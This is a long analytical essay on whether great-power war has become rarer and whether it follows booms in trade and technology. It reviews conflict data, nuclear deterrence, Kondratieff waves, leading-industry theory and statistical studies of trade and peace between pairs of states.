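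Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly as they went on, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits and money. The researchers found no such tendency in large interstate wars, where governments can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. Their simulations of interstate wars without escalation, which multiplied a first-year death toll by the length of the war, produced too few large wars. Adding escalation produced sizes close to the historical record.

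If this is right, a war's size in its first months does little to predict its final size, and a great-power war could start small. However, the evidence on interstate wars is thin. Clauset and colleagues had only 97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts, so they borrowed the pattern of escalation from civil wars. To get the closest match, they also made the interstate wars start 20 times larger and escalate twice as often. No war in the data involved nuclear-armed great powers on both sides, and nuclear weapons could make leaders stop earlier or make the fighting vastly more destructive within hours.

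### The record number of conflicts in 2025

Recent conflict counts could be read as strong evidence against a decline. *UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of the latest figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the most since 1992. The program put deaths from all organised violence at about 244,600, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the program's data and gives the same numbers of conflicts, but a higher total of more than 255,000 deaths.

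These counts do not measure great-power war. Most of the 65 conflicts were within states, and a conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to be included. The interstate cases PRIO lists include Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. None had great powers fighting on opposing sides. The counts also show how many conflicts were under way, not how many began.

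The war in Ukraine bears on Clauset's forecast because it is far above the threshold for a large war. One such war in the 22 years from 2004 to 2025 would be in line with the post-war pace of one every 12.8 years, so the new figures do not show a return to the pace of 1914–39. But they rule out the most peaceful future Clauset considered, in which no large wars began after 2003.

### Nuclear weapons and the near-misses

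Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think that the risk of great-power war fell even if the risk of other wars did not. Before 1945, a government could start a war hoping to win with losses it could bear. Once two rivals can each destroy the other even after being attacked first, winning no longer protects either side from destruction, and both know this in advance. If leaders act on that knowledge, nuclear-armed rivals should have crises and support opposite sides in other countries' wars, but avoid fighting each other directly.

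The Cold War broadly fits this description. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept it secret to avoid a wider war. Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that before the Korean War many American policymakers thought a nuclear war could be won, but that they came to favour coexistence during the fighting in Korea and just after it.

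Nuclear weapons have not prevented all fighting between the states that have them. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025. All three conflicts stayed limited, as supporters of deterrence would expect, but three cases are too few to show that such conflicts always will.

Several near-misses suggest that luck also played a part. The Korean War came close to becoming nuclear, according to research by Rosemary Foot that Spagat and colleagues cite. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, objected. In 1979, a training exercise loaded into American warning computers looked like a mass Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system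 reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

These episodes could mean that deterrence is fragile, or that people become very careful when the stakes are this high. Either way, they make it hard to believe that the risk was close to zero. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban crisis would end in war at between one in three and even. If the lower figure is right and four other crises each carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the average risk since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 would be about 1 per cent a year. That is far below the 6.2 per cent rate for 1816–1945, so the risk could have fallen a great deal despite these near-misses.

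It is harder to show that nuclear weapons caused the fall. American troops stayed in Europe after 1945, colonial empires broke up, and trade between many of the former enemies grew. Mueller argues that memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. The statistical breaks do not help separate these explanations, because the dates of the breaks are uncertain and several of the changes happened at about the same time.

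A lower risk of war does not necessarily mean fewer expected deaths. If nuclear weapons cut the annual chance of a great-power war from 6 to 1 per cent but made such a war ten times as deadly, expected deaths would rise by about two-thirds.

The record is also short, covering only the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, which had no war between nuclear-armed great powers. At the usual 95 per cent level, that rules out only rates of war above about 3.8 per cent a year. This is good evidence that the 1816–1945 rate did not continue, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 2 per cent a year from one of 0.2 per cent.

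## Whether wars cluster after booms in trade and technology

The rates given so far do not take economic conditions into account. Several researchers have compared the long-run record of war with that of prices, leading industries, technology or trade. None tested exactly whether great-power wars start more often after booms in trade and technology, but each tested something close to it.

### Fifty-year waves in the economy

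In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff proposed that capitalist economies move in waves of about fifty years. Each wave has an upswing of two or three decades, when prices rise and business is mostly good, and then a downswing, when prices fall and growth is weaker. Kondratieff thought major wars tended to come during upswings, when states competed harder for markets and raw materials.

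Goldstein tested this on Levy's 64 great-power wars. He used earlier economic historians' dates for the waves, which together gave ten upswings and eleven downswings from 1495 to 1975. He then assigned each war to the phase in which most of it took place, leaving out six that straddled two phases.

| | Upswings | Downswings |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 235 | 246 |
| Great-power wars | 31 | 27 |
| Wars per 100 years | 13.2 | 11.0 |
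| Years with a great-power war under way | 71% | 50% |
| Years with a very severe one under way | 40% | 6% |
| Average battle deaths a year | 126,600 | 5,900 |

Wars were only slightly more frequent in upswings, but they were far deadlier. The world wars account for much of the gap in deaths, but even when Goldstein left out the years after 1892, the rate of war deaths was six times higher in upswings. From the 1520s to 1918, nine consecutive peaks in war deaths came near the end of an upswing. The Second World War was an exception because it came at the start of one.

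Goldstein's explanation in *Toward a Theory of Long Waves* is mainly financial. Growth fills treasuries, so about a decade after production picks up, governments can afford bigger wars. Those wars use up resources and slow growth, and states cannot pay for another big war until their economies recover. Spain's bankruptcy in 1596, for example, brought its army to a halt. Growth also increases competition for resources and markets.

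If this is right, booms make wars larger but not much more common. The result applies only to production and prices, since Goldstein found no long waves in trade. In his sequence, innovation slows around when wars start to get bigger, so the worst wars come when new technology is stagnating. He calls the evidence on innovation tentative.

The dates of the waves come mostly from prices, which is a serious problem because wars raise prices. Goldstein checked the order of events with a Granger method, which tests whether the past values of one series improve predictions of a second series that already use the second series' own past. Since 1790, war deaths have helped to predict later prices in Britain, France and Germany, but prices have not consistently helped to predict war. Historians may therefore have labelled some periods as upswings partly because a big war took place in them.

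The waves may also not exist. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave*, looked for regular cycles in the same war-death data using spectral analysis, which measures how much of the variation in a series occurs at each cycle length. War deaths were more clustered than chance would produce, but no fifty-year cycle stood out. Goldstein's own test for a repeating pattern did find signs of one at fifty to sixty years, with borderline statistical significance.

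Silverberg also explains why researchers keep finding long cycles. In many economic and political series, slow swings are larger than fast ones. The largest swing that a short record can show lasts about half the length of the record, so a century or so of statistics will tend to show a cycle of about fifty years whether or not one exists. Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, report a cycle of 52 to 53 years in world output from 1870 to 2007, but that period is too short for three such cycles. Metz (2011), in *Do Kondratieff waves exist*, says the methods for proving that these cycles are regular are still highly controversial.

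Goldstein replies that the waves need not recur at fixed intervals, because their phases have no fixed length. Silverberg answers that almost any random series would then count as cyclical.

In *The Past and the Future*, written in the late 1980s, Goldstein also used the waves to project that growth would pick up in the 1990s and that the danger of great-power war would be greatest in the 2020s. In *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004*, he found that American growth, inflation and military spending had moved roughly as he expected, and he put the next dangerous phase at about 2015 to 2030. This is weak support, because it covers three series for one country over less than a third of a cycle. Goldstein insisted that he was making a projection and not a prediction.

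### Leading industries and global wars

The political scientists George Modelski, William Thompson and Karen Rasler start from technology instead of prices. Rasler and Thompson argue in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change* that one economy at a time leads the world in new industries, in two bursts. Britain led first in cotton textiles and iron, then in railways and steam. The United States led first in steel, chemicals and electrical goods, then in aircraft, cars and electronics.

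In this theory, a global war comes between the two bursts. The first burst upsets the existing order and funds a navy. The rising economy and its allies then fight a challenger over who will set the rules of world trade, and victory helps bring about the second burst. Rasler and Thompson count five such wars, in 1494–1516, 1580–1608, 1688–1713, 1792–1815 and 1914–45.

Their list has ten bursts of innovation since the late fifteenth century. Five came just before or during the run-up to a global war, and five came after one. A new leading industry would therefore be a poor warning sign without other information, such as whether the previous leading power was in decline. Rasler and Thompson think global war is most likely after such a decline has gone on for a long time.

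They tested the links statistically with nineteenth- and twentieth-century data and found that causation runs both ways. Growth in leading industries came before economic and naval leadership and contributed to war, but war also affected innovation. A technological boom around the time of a war could therefore be partly a result of the war.

Rasler and Thompson's definition of a global war also creates a problem, because it includes only wars that led to a new concentration of economic and naval power under one leader. Their list omits the Thirty Years' War and the Seven Years' War, although both were very large. If a war has to produce a new leader to count, some of the association between global wars and new leading industries follows from the definition.

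Silverberg found no regular cycle in the sea-power data behind this theory either. The periods of naval dominance also changed greatly when he changed the lead a state needed to count as dominant. Rasler and Thompson's schedule puts the next global-war phase in 2030–2050, later than Goldstein's does, although both are based on much the same five centuries of history.

### Technology spreads faster when power is spread out

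Another possibility is that rivalry between states causes both rapid technological change and war. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They compared the speed of adoption with how concentrated power was among states, using this measure:

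C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's power, averaged over six measures: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. C is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power.

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. When C, the measure of concentration, fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, the expected growth in the use of a technology rose from about 4.3 to 5.6 per cent a year. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They also found more wars and militarised disputes when power was less concentrated.

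Their explanation is that governments often protect the firms and workers that a new technology would hurt, but become less willing to do so when they feel threatened from abroad. Sweden's parliament rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, then approved it soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853. A leading supporter compared railways to fortifications.

If rivalry drives both technological booms and war, war could be more common after booms even if they did nothing to cause it. Slowing the technology down would then do little to prevent a war. A forecaster would also do better to look directly at how power is distributed, since a boom would be only an indirect sign of it.

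Iron production and energy use are signs of technology, so the measure of power overlaps with the technology it is supposed to explain. Milner and Solstad removed both and got the same result. Concentration of power also changes slowly and jumped after the world wars, so their 188 years of data contain only a few independent swings, which is a harder problem to fix. They also did not test whether great-power war follows fast adoption of technology.

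### Trade openness and the number of disputes

*The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) counts how many pairs of states were in a militarised dispute in each year from 1870 to 2001. The number rose by about 2 per cent a year, a thirteenfold increase over the period. Trade openness was also much higher at the end than at the start.

Most of the increase in disputes came from the growing number of states, which created more possible pairs. The rate of disputes per pair had no overall trend. It tended to rise until about 1950, with large fluctuations, and then fell back to the level of the 1870s or below.

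Trade openness and disputes rose together from 1870 to 1913 and again from the mid-1970s to 2001, but two series that both rise for decades will seem related even if neither affects the other. When Harrison and Wolf compared individual years, allowing for conflict that persists from one year to the next, higher openness went with fewer disputes. A further test rejected their simple model, so that result is not firm either.

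Harrison and Wolf do not think the frequency of wars should simply be divided by the number of states, because wars create states and new states often fight. They suggest that trade may reduce the desire for war while increasing the ability to wage it. Britain relied heavily on imported food but kept its people fed through both world wars, whereas German and Russian cities went hungry in the First World War despite those countries' much larger farming populations. In a reply to critics, also called *The Frequency of Wars* (2012), they deny that biased data selection produced the upward trend.

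Like Braumoeller's counts of the use of force, these figures are a poor guide to great-power war. Most of the disputes involved smaller states.

### The booms since 1815

Estimating directly how often war follows a boom requires a rule for what counts as a boom. One reasonable rule is that world trade must grow faster than output for at least ten years while a major new group of technologies spreads through the leading economies. An observer could recognise such a boom after ten years, so the test period can be the next 25 years. Starting the test period when the boom ends would not work, because the First World War itself ended the boom before it.

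The table applies this rule using Levy's list of wars. The boom dates are approximate, especially before 1870, when trade figures are poor.

| Boom | Technologies then spreading | Test period | Great-power wars that began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–1870 | Railways, telegraph | 1851–1875 | Four, from the Crimean War (1853) to the Franco-Prussian War (1870) |
| 1870–1895 | Ocean steamships, cheap steel | 1881–1905 | None |
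| 1896–1913 | Electricity, chemicals, cars | 1907–1931 | First World War (1914), Russian Civil War (1918) |
| 1920–1929 (looser rule only) | Electric factories, cars, radio | 1930–1954 | Soviet–Japanese war and Second World War (1939), Korean War (1950) |
| 1950–1973 | Jet aircraft, television, early computers | 1961–1985 | None |
| 1986–2008 | Personal computers, mobile phones, internet | 1997–2021 | None |

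The 1920s do not meet the main rule, because the rise in trade lasted less than ten years and was only a partial recovery from the war. A looser rule would include them and start the test period after 1929. A stricter rule that required trade to be at a record share of output would also exclude 1950–1973, because that share did not return to its late-nineteenth-century level until the 1970s, according to Harrison and Wolf's figures.

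| Rule | Booms followed by a great-power war | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12–77% |
| Looser rule | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Stricter rule | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15–85% |
| Main rule, counting Japan as a great power in 1904 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23–88% |

The intervals, calculated by Wilson's method for small samples, are so wide that the differences between the rules hardly matter. Under the main rule, the true chance of war within 25 years of a boom could be anywhere from about one in ten to three in four.

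Other choices would change the estimate too. Requiring twenty years of growth would exclude the boom of 1896–1913 and leave one war in four cases, but that boom was short only because war broke out. Anyone who compiles such a table today also knows when the wars happened and could easily choose dates that fit them.

An estimate of 40 per cent sounds high, but a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year gives the same figure over 25 years:

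1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

The historical rate of great-power war was higher than that. At Levy's rate since 1816, 4.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such war in 25 years is 66 per cent. Because wars come in clusters, only 55 per cent of the years from 1816 to 2001 were actually followed by the start of a great-power war within 25 years. On this comparison, war was no more likely after a boom than after an ordinary year. The same is true of general wars, which followed one of the five booms, or 20 per cent, compared with 21 per cent expected from the rate since 1816.

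A comparison of yearly rates is slightly more favourable to the idea that booms raise the risk. The five test periods contain 125 years, in which six great-power wars began, and the other 86 years since 1816 had three. In the notation used at the start:

- P(W | B) = 6/125, or 4.8 per cent a year
- P(W | not B) = 3/86, or 3.5 per cent a year

Even if booms had no effect on war, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly half the time. Four of the six wars fell in one test period, 1851–1875, which is why the yearly rate is higher after booms even though most booms were not followed by war.

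Whether a boom came before or after 1945 seems to matter more than the boom itself. Of the five booms that meet the main rule, war followed two of the three before 1945 and neither of the two since. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason for the difference, but five cases are too few to separate their effect from that of trade or technology.

### How many boom years a test would need

Suppose the risk of great-power war is 2 per cent a year in ordinary times and a boom doubles it to 4 per cent. In 450 boom years, a researcher would expect 9 wars if booms had no effect and 18 if they doubled the risk. Treating 15 or more wars as evidence of an effect would give a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time and detect a real doubling about 80 per cent of the time. A test that also allowed for booms reducing the risk would need about 570 boom years.

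The main rule has produced only 125 test years since 1816. At that pace, collecting 450 would take about 760 years of history, and collecting 570 would take about 960. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the ordinary rate is known exactly and that wars start independently of one another.

Goldstein's five centuries of data allow a stronger test because great-power wars used to be so common. If the rate of war had been twice as high in upswings, about 38 of his 58 wars would be expected in them. Only 31 occurred then, and a doubled rate would produce a number that low less than 5 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence against a doubling, but it applies only to upswings dated largely by prices, and most of the wars took place before industrialisation.

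### Why 1914 and 1939 are not enough

The idea that booms lead to war often rests on the two world wars. Cases chosen because they ended in war cannot show how often booms end peacefully. Such a sample leaves out the booms of 1870–1895, 1950–1973 and 1986–2008, which did not end in great-power war.

Starting with wars and looking back for booms also makes the connection seem stronger than it is. Six of the nine great-power wars since 1816 (67 per cent) began in a test period after a boom. But those periods cover 59 per cent of the years since 1816, so wars scattered at random would have produced almost the same result.

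The two world wars also followed opposite trends in trade, which grew before 1914 and shrank in the 1930s. The Second World War is in the table only under the looser rule, because of a partial recovery in trade that had ended ten years earlier. Neither the theory that trade booms lead to war nor the theory that collapsing trade does fits both wars.

Goldstein tries to explain the exception by arguing that the First World War left the question of leadership unsettled, so the next war came early. He admits that he devised this explanation to fit the case. Both wars did follow a rapid spread of new technology, but technology also spread rapidly in 1881–1905, 1961–1985 and 1997–2021, when no great-power war began.

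## Whether trade between two states makes war between them less likely

There have been too few booms in technology and trade to show whether trade itself affects the risk of war. Most researchers therefore study pairs of states, thousands of which can be observed over many decades. With this larger sample, they can test whether two states that trade heavily fight less often than similar pairs that trade less.

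### Deterrence and vulnerability

According to Thoenig's *Trade in the shadow of war* (2024), the idea that commerce brings peace dates back to Montesquieu in 1748. The modern version rests on the opportunity cost of war, which is what a state gives up by fighting. Suppose a government expects to gain 5 per cent of its output from a war and to lose 4 per cent through death and destruction. It has a reason to fight, but not if the war would also end trade worth 2 per cent of output.

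The opposing argument is that dependence makes a state vulnerable. A rival that supplies its oil, metals or advanced chips can stop selling them. China blocked exports of certain rare-earth metals to the United States in 2025, as Grinberg notes in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*. A government that fears losing supplies may try to seize them by force, as Japan did in 1941. Trade also gives states more to quarrel over, including tariffs, debts and shipping routes, and a rival can spend its profits from trade on weapons.

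One weakness of the deterrence argument is that when war would be expensive for both states, each can demand more from the other, knowing that the other has more to lose. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) concludes that the fear of losing trade or capital may sometimes prevent minor clashes but will usually fail to prevent militarised disputes.

"Investing in the Peace" (2001) argues that economic ties can help prevent war by letting governments show how serious they are without using force. A government that threatens war frightens investors, and capital leaves the country. If it keeps up the threat despite that loss, its rival learns that it is not bluffing, and the two can settle on terms that reflect this. In the paper's data, states with closer capital ties had more peaceful relations, even after accounting for trade and democracy. Such signals do not always prevent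 war, since the European powers had invested heavily in one another by 1914.

### The estimate that trade cuts the risk by a third

The best-known evidence that trade deters war comes from *Causes of Peace*, by the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett (2001). They studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992. For each pair, they divided the trade between the two states by each state's output and used the lower figure. Their main outcome was the start of a fatal dispute, a militarised dispute in which at least one soldier died.

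Peaceful relations encourage trade, so a simple comparison could overstate how much trade contributes to peace. Oneal and Russett therefore applied the Granger method, which Goldstein had used for wars and prices, to seven years of past trade and disputes. They also allowed for democracy, alliances, distance, relative power and shared membership of international organisations.

For two neighbouring minor powers with little trade, the estimated chance of a fatal dispute was 0.86 per cent a year. Raising their trade from the 10th to the 90th percentile of neighbouring pairs lowered the estimate to 0.58 per cent, a fall of 32 per cent. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such dispute would drop from about 19 to 14 per cent. Even at the 90th percentile, trade equalled only 1.25 per cent of the less dependent state's output.

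The effect on disputes of all kinds was smaller, at 20 per cent. Democracy mattered much more than trade. If both states were highly democratic, the risk of a fatal dispute was 86 per cent lower.

Oneal and Russett left out all but the first year of each world war because trade figures for the other years are patchy. Their main results therefore exclude two of the most important cases for studying great-power war: Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States, both in 1941.

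### Barbieri's opposite result

*Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri 1996) found that close economic ties made militarised disputes more likely. Its data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 14,341 yearly observations of pairs of states, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Trade was most likely to promote peace when the two states depended on each other about equally.

Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, attribute the disagreement mainly to measurement. Barbieri divided the trade between two states by each state's total trade, where Oneal and Russett divided it by output. If the two shares are a and b, her measure of interdependence is:

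√(ab) × (1 − |a − b|)

Barbieri's measure of interdependence has two parts. The first is high when the relationship is a large part of both states' trade, and the second is high when they depend on it equally. Two poor neighbours that trade little overall, but mostly with each other, score very high on this measure and low on Oneal and Russett's. Neighbours also have more to fight over, such as borders and resources. Barbieri controlled for whether states shared a border, but that may not capture everything that makes neighbours quarrel.

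The studies also cover different periods. Barbieri's data end before the Second World War, while more than a third of the years in Oneal and Russett's study fall after 1945. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal 1999), a reply to critics, used data from 1950 to 1992 and again found that trade reduced conflict, but this does not settle whether trade did so before 1914.

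Barbieri found no effect of trade on wars, as opposed to disputes, but the 14 wars in the data are too few to rule one out. If half the pairs of states traded heavily and this cut their risk of war by a third, about six of the 14 wars would be between heavy traders and eight between the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### Whether peace causes trade

Conflict reduces trade. In Oneal and Russett's data, a fatal dispute between two states cut their trade by about 33 per cent the following year and 26 per cent the year after that. If traders also avoid countries that look likely to fight, low trade could be a result of hostility rather than a cause of it.

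Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny tested whether trade reduces conflict in 2004 using simultaneous equations, which estimate the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade together. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) describes their study as one of two that found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict.

Hegre and colleagues reply that both studies left out important controls. Large states and close neighbours trade more and fight more, so a model that does not fully account for size and distance will miss any peaceful effect of trade. When they added these controls, the effect returned. They also argue that if war deprives states of trade, leaders should consider that loss beforehand. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the loss is large enough to change many decisions.

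Disputes between different pairs of states are also often connected, as they were in 1914. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* reports that trade and the other supposed causes of peace lose most of their statistical power once the model accounts for these connections and for geography, although pairs of democracies still have fewer disputes. The evidence that trade has an effect is therefore weaker than a sample of 10,000 pairs suggests.

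### Trade with everyone else

A state can be very open to trade without depending on its rival. In 2008 the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig argued that this distinction is crucial, because trade with third countries can reduce the economic losses from a war between two states. A country can buy more from abroad when war damages its own industry, which helps most if it already has many suppliers in countries outside the war.

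Thoenig's later survey gives a simple formula for this. For a war between two equally matched states that lowers productivity in both by 8 per cent, it is roughly:

C = 8 + 0.46b − 0.054m

Here C is the economic cost of the war to one state, as a percentage of its consumption, b is the percentage of its spending that goes on imports from the rival, and m is the percentage that goes on imports from all other countries. A state with b = 5 and m = 20 would lose about 9.2 per cent of its consumption. If it doubled its imports from third countries, the loss would fall to about 8.1 per cent.

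Martin, Mayer and Thoenig tested the idea on data from 1950 to 2000. According to Thoenig, they found that trade between two states made a militarised dispute less likely, that trade with third countries made it more likely, and that these effects were sizeable for states close to each other. Morelli and Sonno combined the two kinds of trade into one ratio and got a consistent result. Thoenig also reviews a 2012 study by Vicard, which found that trade with third countries made disputes that escalated to war more likely, but that trade between the two states did not make them significantly less likely.

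Lee and Pyun disagree about trade with third countries, finding that openness to world trade also promotes peace, especially between states far from each other. Trade between the two states themselves has a larger effect when they share a border. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), reports 243,225 yearly observations of pairs of states from the same half-century. Since both teams studied the same period, their disagreement over global trade probably comes from differences in method.

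Russia and Ukraine show how hard it is to draw conclusions from a single case. Thoenig estimates that a major war with Russia would have cost Ukraine 18 per cent of its consumption in the mid-1990s but less than 9 per cent in 2018, as Ukraine traded more with other countries. This fits the theory that weaker trade ties made war more likely. However, in the model, the probability that the two countries would settle a dispute peacefully remained at 100 per cent until 2014, the year fighting began. The fighting also caused part of the later decline in trade. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7 per cent in 2012 to 9.9 per cent in 2016.

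### Copeland on expected trade

All of these studies measure past trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about future trade. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to stay at peace. If it expects its partner to cut off trade, it has little future trade to protect and may attack before it becomes weaker. The same level of trade can therefore encourage either peace or war, depending on what leaders expect.

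A promise to keep trading may not be enough, because the partner could break it later. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Morelli and Sonno list six developments that Copeland thinks could make a partner less reliable, including fear of the dependent state's growth, opposition from the partner's legislature, and a shortage of raw materials that leads the partner to look for them elsewhere.

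Copeland examined 40 periods of conflict between great powers from 1790 to 1991. According to Morelli and Sonno, economic interdependence had almost nothing to do with a quarter of them, was a moderate to strong factor in half, and was clearly important in the remaining quarter. Copeland judged that his own theory fitted almost all of the 30 cases in which interdependence played a part. Realist theory, which expects dependence to cause conflict, fitted about a third of them, and the theory that trade deters war fitted about a tenth.

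This tally cannot show how often trade prevents war because Copeland chose only cases in which conflict occurred, as Morelli and Sonno point out. The cases are better evidence of how leaders reasoned when trade failed to prevent conflict. But Copeland had to judge what those leaders expected, and a scholar who knows that a war followed may find pessimism in the records more easily.

Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory statistically, using past trends in trade as a stand-in for expectations about future trade. They compared three pairs of states that all ended at the same level of trade. The chance of a fatal dispute was 0.58 per cent a year if trade had been steady, 0.61 per cent if it had been rising, and 0.55 per cent if it had been falling. Copeland's theory predicts the highest risk for the pair with falling trade, which had the lowest. But past trends are a crude measure of what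 leaders expect, because an embargo can suddenly end years of growing trade.

### A bargaining model of the United States and China

If war destroys trade and much else, two governments should prefer almost any settlement to fighting. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) explains why governments might still fail to reach one. In its model, each leader knows roughly how much consumption both countries would lose in a war, but also has private information about what the war would be worth in other ways, such as prestige or territory. A leader's net loss from war is the economic loss minus the value of these other gains.

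The two leaders then negotiate in three steps:

1. Each announces how costly war would be for them.
2. If the two announced costs add up to more than zero, they keep the peace. The leader with the higher announced cost makes a concession worth half the difference.
3. If the costs add up to zero or less, the talks fail and war begins.

A leader who admits that war would be very costly has to concede more, so both leaders understate their costs. The best announcement for a leader whose country would lose C₁, facing a rival that would lose C₂, is:

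¾C₁ − ¼C₂ − ⅔ × (private gain)

The table gives invented examples in which war would cost each country 14 per cent of its consumption.

| Private gains (A, B) | True costs (A, B) | Announced costs (A, B) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 11, 11 | 5, 5 | Peace, no concession |
| 3, 9 | 11, 5 | 5, 1 | Peace, A concedes 2 |
| 12, 12 | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | War |

In the last case, both leaders would be better off at peace, but each pretends that war would bring a small gain. Neither can tell whether the other is bluffing.

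The chance of a settlement is ((C₁ + C₂)/η)², up to a maximum of 100 per cent, where η measures the leaders' uncertainty about each other. With η = 32, the countries in the table would settle 77 per cent of their disputes. If A reduces its dependence on B so that war would cost A 13 per cent, A gains leverage and B has to concede half a point on average. But the chance of a settlement falls to 71 per cent, because A has less reason to compromise.

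Mayer and colleagues apply the model to a conventional war between the United States and China, in which damage to production would cut output by 13 per cent. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China had to make concessions worth about 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace. These concessions shrank as the United States came to rely on Chinese goods, and by 2015 China no longer had to make them. Over the same years, growing trade made a peaceful settlement more likely.

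They then simulate a 25 per cent rise in the cost of importing from China, starting from 2018. American imports from China fall to about a third of their previous level, and the chance of settling a dispute drops from 100 to about 97 per cent. A fall of only 1.5 per cent in the two countries' combined cost of war is enough to cause that drop, since 0.985² is about 0.97. The United States gains almost no leverage, because China sells less to America and in turn buys less from it, so China also has less to lose.

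Mayer and colleagues calculate that, leaving war aside, a tariff of about 13 per cent on Chinese goods would be best for American consumers. A large buyer can use a tariff to push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. When the risk of war is included, the best tariff falls to 8 per cent. It returns to 13 per cent only if the initial chance of settling a dispute is below 60 per cent, because war is then so likely that reducing the damage it would do matters more than preventing it.

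These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check. No data show how well American and Chinese leaders understand each other's intentions, so the starting figure of 100 per cent is an assumption. The three-point fall applies to each serious dispute, not to each year. If one arose every 20 years, it would add about 0.15 percentage points to the annual risk of war.

Trade also accounts for little of the estimated loss from a war. The estimated American loss peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of consumption, of which only about 1.3 points came from lost trade. A nuclear war would be so destructive that lost trade would hardly matter. The model is more useful for showing that leverage and safety can conflict than for measuring the risk.

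### Trade between enemies

Trade can deter war only if leaders expect war to interrupt it, and war does not always interrupt trade. Grinberg finds that in most great-power wars since the Crimean War, the warring states chose to keep some trade going with each other. Russia sold raw materials to Britain during the Crimean War. India exported steel, iron and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war. Russian gas crossed Ukraine by pipeline for nearly three years after Russia's 2022 invasion.

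Grinberg explains trade between enemies during war by how long the enemy needs to turn a product into military strength. Weapons and food can help an army at once, while raw materials take longer, so a government that expects a short war may let its firms keep selling raw materials. Britain at first allowed exports of cotton, jute and steel to Germany in the First World War because it expected the fighting to end quickly. Governments also protect industries that cannot easily find another supplier. Britain licensed imports of German needles for its textile mills in the middle of that war. States are most likely to cut off trade completely when their survival is at risk.

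Studies of trade figures disagree about how much war reduces trade. Barbieri and Levy (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, looked at seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that war had no significant effect on trade in most cases. Glick and Taylor (2005), in *Collateral Damage*, used a much larger set of countries from 1870 to 1997, including both world wars. Thoenig reports their estimates that trade between enemies fell by 85 per cent and trade with neutral countries by 12 per cent, and that both took about ten years to recover. Glick and Taylor put the cost of lost trade in the First World War at twice the economic value of the lives lost.

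The larger study is the better guide to a long war between great powers. But leaders decide whether to fight before they know how long a war will last. If they expect to win quickly and keep most of their trade, the trade they would lose in a long war will do little to deter them.

### From pairs of states to great-power war

The studies of pairs of states do not justify applying the one-third reduction directly to great-power war. Levy's list gives a peacetime rate of about 3.7 per cent a year since 1816, which a 32 per cent cut would lower to about 2.5 per cent. But Oneal and Russett calculated their figure for two minor powers and for disputes that may have killed only one soldier. Few such disputes become wars, and trade may affect the start of a dispute differently from its escalation.

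Great-power wars spread from one pair of states to others. Even if trade makes two states less likely to start a war with each other, it may not keep them out of a war their allies started.

Globalisation also changes many trading relationships at once, so a worldwide trade boom could weaken deterrence between two states even as they trade more with each other. Suppose imports from a rival double from 2 to 4 per cent of a state's spending, while imports from everyone else double from 20 to 40 per cent. By Thoenig's formula, the cost of war with that rival falls slightly, from about 7.8 to 7.7 per cent of consumption. The opposite could hold for a pair as closely tied as the United States and China. Thoenig estimates that ending all foreign trade would make their disputes slightly harder to settle, but disputes between most neighbouring countries easier to settle.

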